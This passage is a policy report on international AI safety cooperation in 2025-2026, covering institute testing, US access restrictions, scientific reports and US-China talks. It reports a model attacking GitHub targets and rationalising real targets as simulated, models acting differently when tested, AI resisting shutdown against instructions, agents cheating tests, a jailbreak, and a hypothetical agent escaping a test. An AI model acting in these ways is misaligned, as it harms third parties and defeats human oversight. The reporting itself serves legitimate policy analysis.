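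In a third exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants focused on problems with testing methods rather than on scores, because few people had experience testing agents. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not among the nine participants the network named for the second and third exercises.

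The two later exercises are more useful for explaining why institutes might disagree than for measuring how much they disagree. In the second, the institutes largely divided the languages among themselves, so a lower score in Kiswahili than in French could come from the model, the translation or the people who marked the answers. To separate these causes, several institutes would have to give the same model the same task in the same language and publish every score.

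Results from a single institute suggest how large the differences could be. News reports said that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If one country's institute published its fastest run and another's published its median, the same model would look about three times as fast in the first country, even though neither institute had made a mistake.

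The number of runs matters even more for rare behaviour. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident many times from one point in the record, and the model began the attack on GitHub in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent of replays. If a model misbehaves in 13 per cent of runs, an institute that runs the test ten times has about a one-in-four chance (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25) of never seeing it, so two careful institutes could easily report opposite findings.

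A July 2026 commentary for the Atlantic Council argued that governments, companies and researchers increasingly develop separate methods, which makes it hard to compare results or learn from them together. It proposed a federated network whose members would exchange benchmarks, techniques and, where appropriate, data, and would report incidents in the same way. The institutes' joint exercises are a start on that exchange, but they have mostly used older models with public weights. The institutes test the strongest models alone or in pairs. In 2024, the American and British institutes both had access to a model before its release and tested it jointly.

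### What the new names changed

Britain narrowed the remit of its AI institute, UK AISI, when it renamed it in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. It continued to test frontier models, and a minister told Parliament that it had tested more than 30 by April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament.

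UK AISI also continued to research loss of control, which was part of the original 2023 sense of safety, although the institute has "Security" in its name. After the GitHub incident, it investigated why Mythos 5 had carried on. It repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test, and the model often acknowledged the possible harm but continued. In its internal reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated ones to justify what it was doing.

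Since October 2026 the institute has wanted to influence how companies develop models, in addition to testing the resulting models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge during development, before a model is ready for release, and describes practices that could later become formal technical standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

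The American change went further. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute's main task was to develop standards for safe and secure AI and to test models for safety risks. When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, the US Department of Commerce kept part of that work, including guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The department added work on rivals' systems, such as tests for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. The Biden administration had used the institute to build common ground with allies, but CAISI now also had to oppose some of those allies' laws, as the department told it to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

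CAISI's focus under the list is "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The list does not mention loss of control, but it does not exclude other subjects. CAISI has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, which is relevant to judging whether a model's good behaviour is genuine.

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows President Trump's September order on official terms. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost word for word the tasks of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". UK AISI used the new name at once, in a sentence that called the centre a partner in its technical work.

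CAISI's freedom to publish matters more than its name. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave other agencies the lead on frontier models. Gizmodo reported that people familiar with the matter had told The Wall Street Journal that CAISI would probably keep testing models internally, but its ability to share the findings with the public was in doubt. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the order, so it can evidently still publish on Chinese models. Foreign institutes would lose more if it stopped publishing on American models, because they can't examine those without permission.

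The NIST consortium was the second American body to lose "safety" from its name. Companies, universities and other organisations use it to advise on how to measure AI. It started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members, and told existing ones to sign an amendment accepting its wider scope. MeriTalk reported that this scope includes AI-enabled science and promoting the use of American AI.

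It is hard to say what the consortium dropped. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. The six new task groups cover testing, the annotation of risks, evaluation methods, documentation, chemical and biological security, and the bias and limitations of generative AI. The group on bias is unexpected given the consortium's name, and Britain had dropped the subject from its own institute a year earlier.

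### The June block on foreign nationals

American restrictions on access began with customers. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by "any foreign national". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid problems in complying.

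Lutnick's letter cited technologies essential to national security. The immediate dispute was over a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to a Politico report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass did not remove the model's protections in that way, but they were reportedly unconvinced. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 could be released to the public, but at first only a limited group of approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

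The block did not keep British testers out for long, since UK AISI was running its ill-fated test of Mythos 5 in July. But it showed that the US government could cut off foreigners' access to an American model overnight. The government used a formal order under export-control powers, so there was at least a document that others could read and dispute.

Its later interventions were less formal. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a single source, that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wrote to employees that this was not the arrangement the company preferred for the long term. In July, two people told CNBC that the companies would need government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who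 gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called the companies' participation voluntary.

By August the administration had completed its framework for testing advanced models but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to three sources quoted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments had to guess on what terms a company might share a model with them.

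### The September dispute over UK AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026, without first giving UK AISI access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it that same week.

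At that point this was one company's decision about one model. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. According to Mint, the official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

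Business Standard reported that an unnamed British official had confirmed this account to Bloomberg, that the White House and Anthropic did not immediately respond, and that OpenAI declined to comment. No named American official confirmed it. In public, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. It said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

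The American reason makes sense. If a new model can find weaknesses in software that US agencies use, those agencies have an interest in fixing them before anyone else sees what the model can do. They could want this without distrusting Britain, and none of the officials quoted mentioned the GitHub incident. The claim that this was the policy for every new model is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American officials had already finished with Astra by then.

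It is also uncertain whether the request led Anthropic to limit access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, and the timing fits. But Politico's report came about three weeks after the release, and Anthropic said only that access was limited to American organisations. The company may have been following a request, or it may have acted on its own, out of caution after the June order.

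The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan said that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. "Retain" was a diplomatic word, since it implies that Britain had not lost access, and ministers had never confirmed any wider loss.

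Narayan named one model that UK AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was weak evidence of a reversal, because the reports in September had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November is much better evidence, at least for OpenAI. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because the review it published with UK AISI on 23 October concerned Mythos 5, a model the institute already had. The clearest sign would be UK AISI receiving Anthropic's next restricted model before its release.

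### Testing without a right to test

If Politico's account is correct, the United States restricted its closest partner in AI testing from seeing models, then lifted the restriction within weeks. The White House needed only to ask the companies, without a statute or public explanation. Their agreements with UK AISI were voluntary, so they could comply without breaking any legal duty to Britain. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

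Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, goes further, calling any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", TNW reports. His reason is that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. American officials could then see early access for foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. CAISI has been instructed to resist foreign regulation, which gives this argument some support.

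But the reversal counts against it. American companies benefit from British testing, since UK AISI has repeatedly found flaws that they then fixed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the British institute has more capacity overall than CAISI. If the White House shuts the institute out, it therefore loses some of the best outside scrutiny of American models, including some that US agencies may want to use. This may help explain why British lobbying succeeded so quickly, though no American official has given a reason.

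A legal right to test would make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute has "no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models, and that governments should make testing mandatory. The EU already has some of these powers, as its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, or appoint independent experts to do so, under published rules. RUSI contrasts this with the American system, in which officials use a classified threshold to decide which models to preview.

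According to RUSI, companies are reluctant to show their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator and can use what it learns against them. UK AISI can't fine anybody, which is probably one reason developers have shown it so much. If Parliament gave the institute power to demand access to finished models, companies might stop volunteering unfinished ones.

Even a strong law applies to a model only when its developer wants to offer it in that country. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, so neither Britain nor the EU could have threatened to take it off the market. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

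Models with public weights are the only ones that no government can withhold from foreign testers. UK AISI estimates that they trail the strongest closed models by four to six months, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. An institute without access to American models could study similar abilities then, but attackers would have them at the same time, so the institute could not warn anyone in advance.

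## Shared scientific reports and research priorities

Shared scientific reports are the part of international cooperation that depends least on leaders, because scientists can review published research without anyone's permission. A safety institute, by comparison, needs the developer's agreement to examine a closed model. The main ones are the International AI Safety Report, the reports of a UN scientific panel, and the Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for research. Governments still choose some of the people involved, pay some of the costs and decide what to do with the findings.

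### Who writes the reports

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content. Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members comment on a draft but can't veto it. The report makes no policy recommendations and need not reflect the views of the governments that support it, so a government can back it with little political risk.

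UK AISI and Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat. Rebecca Finlay describes the report as UK-funded in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She heads the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations.

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's 40 proposed members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European states voted in favour. Mila reports that the members come from 37 countries and serve for three years in a personal capacity. Two are American, despite the US vote against the appointments. Bengio co-chairs the panel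 with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The panel published its first findings in July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contributed money or services. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat.

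The Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses of AI, so the panel can assess whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so. Its mandate also requires it to inform policy without prescribing any, which left the co-chairs little room to make recommendations. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs deliberately made none, because recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

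Singapore's government organised the meetings behind the third document, the Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the latest edition after a two-day conference in May 2026. They started from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, sent participants a draft and revised it over several rounds. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The document covers only technical research, not policy research.

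The three projects also treat disagreement differently. In the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, the experts wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The UN panel describes its text as a broad consensus and does not expect members to endorse every point. A minister who reads that disclaimer can't tell whether two members or fifteen rejected a particular finding. The Singapore writers looked for points of broad agreement, so a contested research priority may be missing from their text.

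### The United States drops out

Thirty countries nominated advisers for the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025. The advisers included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The EU, the OECD and the UN also sent representatives. The second edition, published in February 2026, lists the same three organisations and all the same countries except the United States.

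Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The US government did not explain its decision at the time. It probably left the advisory panel during the winter, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries in a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The United States also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, so it may have objected to international commitments in general rather than to anything in the report.

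The practical loss seems small. Researchers at American universities still helped write the second edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. But American officials now have less reason to treat the report as a common starting point in negotiations, which was much of its purpose. China stayed on the advisory panel, but no Chinese developer is listed as a reviewer of the second edition, although Zhipu had reviewed the first.

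### What the reports agree on

The International AI Safety Report and the UN report both describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act before the evidence is clear may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may be too late to prevent harm. Both reports also say that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use. A developer could therefore release a model with dangerous abilities that its tests missed.

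They agree that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The UN panel cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three reports were independent, because many of the same people wrote them. Bengio chairs one project, co-chairs another and sits on the steering committee of the third. At least four other members of the UN panel had worked on the International AI Safety Report as writers or advisers. The Singapore writers also used that report as a source. The overlap helps the projects use the same terms, but it can also lead them to repeat one another's mistakes.

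The reports differ more on biological weapons. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that a major attack with AI's help may be possible "within months or years". The UN panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but considers the extent of the danger poorly understood. The second International AI Safety Report records that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models would give novices real help. All three statements could be true, but the first is far more alarming than the second. A text that forty people from different fields have to accept, like the UN panel's, will probably be more cautious than a research agenda.

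The projects have also started to divide the work. The second International AI Safety Report covers only risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio and colleagues say the narrower scope complements the UN panel's work. The panel covers many harms that have little to do with frontier models. For example, it cites a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "smallpox" became "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides".

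Finlay thinks these efforts have still been moving largely in isolation. She wants the UN's Global Dialogue to connect them, and the network of safety institutes to work with the UN panel on what to measure and how. The shared membership shows that the scientists are hardly isolated from one another, but their reports go to different audiences, and no official has the job of reconciling their findings.

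All of these reports have trouble keeping up with the technology. Bengio's team finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced such strong test results for a new model, o3, that Bengio added a note warning that AI had become more capable since the team finished. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs on particular topics before its first full report in 2027.

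### Whether the UN panel is independent

Governments disagreed about the panel's independence when negotiating its design. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

A week after the preliminary report appeared, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown how it protects itself from companies or governments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that it names its donors without giving the amounts or conditions, and that it publishes no declarations of members' interests. This matters because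 one member works for Google DeepMind and another for Microsoft, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*.

The critics also object to how the panel handles evidence. Its mandate is to document both scientific agreement and disagreement, but they think it played down the disagreement. The panel warns that developers assess their own systems, then relies heavily on data from developers and organisations close to them. The critics question why catastrophic risk gets so much attention, since this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

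The panel does not appear to have replied in public, but its report addresses part of the criticism. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and they had full discretion over the report's contents, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The complaint about catastrophic risk is also debatable, because most of the report's seven findings chapters cover other subjects, such as jobs, human rights and children.

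The report does not answer the criticism about funding and conflicts of interest. Readers can't learn from a member's promise to refuse instructions whether that member owns shares in a company the panel is assessing. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and Tucker and colleagues want the panel to be similarly open. They also propose a committee on conflicts of interest, published records of its deliberations and a pooled fund that no single donor controls. The panel could adopt some of these changes itself, but the funding depends on governments.

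One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the panel. By the critics' standards, the International AI Safety Report is also open to criticism, because it relies heavily on one government for money and staff. Bengio wrote in the first edition that Britain had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Readers have to take that independence largely on trust, as they do the UN panel's.

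### What rivals can afford to share

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can share with little risk to themselves. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. A crash can frighten passengers away from flying, so each company gains when the other avoids one. Similarly, an AI disaster in one country could harm people elsewhere and turn the public against every developer.

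Their examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, evaluation methods and ways to verify what a developer has done. One idea is to build mechanisms into computer hardware that let a company or state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. The table lists some of the document's research priorities and what a developer might lose by sharing the results.

| What developers could share | How it would help | What it might cost |
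|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | Developers could stop at comparable points | Little, since a threshold need not reveal how a model works |
| Filters that remove weapons-related or abusive material from training data | Models would learn less that is dangerous | Little, unless the filter reveals what material to look for |
| Incident reports | Others could fix the same weakness | Embarrassment, lawsuits and clues for attackers |
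| Tests for dangerous abilities | Results would be easier to compare | Questions could leak to attackers or into training data |
| Ways to make agents reliable | Fewer accidents | A better product for the rival |

The argument applies less well to reliability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call concerns about reliability and security leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. If so, the first company to solve the problem could win many customers, so it has a strong reason to keep the solution to itself. Thresholds are easier to share because they concern when to stop rather than how to build something better.

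The document also claims that no company or country benefits from an AI incident. This is too strong, because a company may gain customers when a rival's model fails, and a government may welcome a failure that embarrasses an adversary. The claim is most plausible when the damage would spread to everyone, as with a pandemic or a widely copied cyberattack.

Aviation also has institutions that AI lacks. Finlay points out that in 1944 governments created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced differing national rules with a single framework. Boeing and Airbus can share safety information within a system that both already have to follow. OpenAI and Alibaba have no common regulator, and their governments treat AI as a military asset as well as a product.

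### How much joint work there is

The list of contributors to the Singapore Consensus is good evidence that researchers from rival countries still talk. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part. The list names nobody from CAISI, the American institute, so it apparently did not take part even though American companies did.

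These scientists also gave more specific advice in a companion report on AI agents, which drew on input from leading developers and on official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it. Engineers in any of those places could apply these principles without waiting for their governments to agree on a law.

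There is much less evidence that researchers in the three powers carry out studies together. Someone can join a list of contributors by attending a meeting for two days and commenting on a draft, whereas a joint experiment takes months and needs money, equipment and access to models. We therefore can't tell from the Singapore document whether joint research is growing or shrinking. Counts of safety papers with American, Chinese and European co-authors would be a better measure, as would records of joint grants and refused visas.

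Export rules can interrupt joint work on closed American models. The US block on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, but a university planning a year-long project with foreign staff would have to allow for another one. Models with public weights are a safer choice for such a project.

### What the science has changed in policy

The reports have had some influence on how governments discuss AI. Chinese law uses the same risk categories as the International AI Safety Report, although that doesn't prove the report was the source. Participants in the July meeting described by Tanner and colleagues thought the UN panel had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. This may be the panel's most useful contribution for governments without their own specialists.

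The reports have had much less effect on what governments promise. In his foreword to the second International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security critical priorities and highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Later that month, his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration did not name any dangers or set any thresholds.

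Companies have done more, but this is hard to attribute to the reports. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most had other reasons, including the Seoul pledge and the new laws in Europe and California.

Getting companies to use existing safety methods may matter more than further scientific agreement. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with these methods. They want stronger incentives and accountability so that companies use them, but scientists have no power to impose either.

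## US-China talks and the competing groups of states

Scientists can recommend safety methods in the shared reports, but only governments can require developers to use them. Most of the leading developers are under the authority of the US or Chinese government. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their officials said a little more about AI after each meeting. Other governments were joining groups led by one of the two powers or looking for ways to avoid relying on either.

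### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that it had helped bring AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments. The introduction to DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more cautious, describing the new channels for dialogue as having "uncertain promise". In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said Beijing was ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

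Trade officials then handled most of the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). The channel was meant for incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that Bessent and He would lead an AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations, and that they had already held its first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This explains why both governments referred a few days later to the "next" exchange.

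Putting AI into the trade talks assigned it to two senior officials, Bessent and He, who already met regularly. But they also have to deal with tariffs, farm goods and rare earths, and the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). If the truce collapsed, they would have to keep the AI channel open while fighting over tariffs. Neither official commands soldiers or supervises AI developers. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which might have been a better place to handle some of the AI questions.

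Trump and Xi sounded far apart on AI around their Washington summit. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control.

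### The two September texts

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as a fact sheet late on 25 September. The Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
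|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
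| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout the passage |

The two passages are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording. "By" and "in" November hardly differ in practice, and the commerce ministry's version was "before the end of November". Both governments promised a channel without saying when it would open.

The two governments disagreed openly only about what to call the technology. Yangcheng Evening News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about "super intelligence", said it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. It added that the technology was still developing and that everyone could keep discussing the matter. The ministry was politely declining to use the term. Since both governments mean AI in general, the difference does not harm the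 incident channel, but it shows that the White House reported an agreement that Beijing did not confirm.

The format was closer to American preferences. On 28 September a reporter asked whether China, which had favoured broad multilateral rules, had accepted Washington's narrower approach of safety talks and warnings between particular countries. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry answered that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*). Beijing can do both, and talking to Washington does little to weaken its position at the UN.

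Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Washington was therefore willing to make arrangements with its main rival that it would not accept from an international organisation.

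### What each side said about Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the November meeting by saying that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange on testing would have been new, because China does not take part in the safety institutes' joint exercises. It would also have been useful, because American testers look mainly for dangerous abilities, while the published Chinese tests check mainly for forbidden content.

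Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has one sentence on AI, near the end of Xi's remarks. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua also reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", his term for the technology.

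The sentence about human control is also Xi's opinion rather than a joint commitment. Xinhua separately reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. It doesn't connect that plan to AI or mention the dialogue, the incident channel, an exchange on testing or any military use of AI. He Lifeng attended the meeting and Bessent had travelled to China for it, so the heads of the dialogue could easily have held a session there, but Xinhua doesn't report one.

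A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The evidence for the agreement is therefore an American minister's account and a Chinese text that is compatible with it but much vaguer.

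The idea had a precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both governments included this agreement in their published accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version covers far more, since many major military operations don't involve nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that China accepted it. It will become much more credible if Chinese officials repeat the point in their own words.

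Trump's remarks on AI regulation varied within a single day. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's position. The same day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*).

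On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would contain or when officials would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Trump shares Kratsios's objection to rules made by many governments together, but that objection applies less to guardrails made by "the two of us", as he put it. His position had still shifted somewhat since September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

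### What the channel still lacks

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it would be a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

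To see why these gaps matter, suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks out of the test and into the computers of a Chinese power company. Engineers in China notice the intrusion within an hour and trace it to the United States, but they can't tell whether a model did this by itself or an American agency sent it. The developer may not yet know that anything has happened.

For the channel to help, a Chinese official would need to know whom to call and whether an intrusion that has done no damage warrants a call. The American who answers would need a way to reach the developer quickly and the authority to pass on what the developer finds. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction. But he says it is unclear how either government would assure the other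 that no deliberate attack was under way.

A denial alone would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The developer's logs would be better evidence if nobody could have altered them, and keeping such logs is one of the voluntary American practices of October 2026. But a rival could also learn from the logs how a model works and what it can do, so officials might refuse to hand them over. The two governments could settle this in advance, for example by agreeing on a short list of facts that each would share, which would be much easier than improvising one during an emergency.

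The channel's usefulness also depends on which incidents it covers. If it is only for national-security emergencies, as Bessent and He discussed, officials will seldom use it and may be out of practice when they need it. They may get too many messages to read carefully if it covers every misbehaving AI agent. A sensible arrangement would probably include routine contact about small incidents and regular drills. Neither government has announced such an arrangement, and VOA reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operating.

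The military understanding has even more gaps. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to satisfy the rule. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, a general could approve a campaign and let software choose hundreds of targets the same day.

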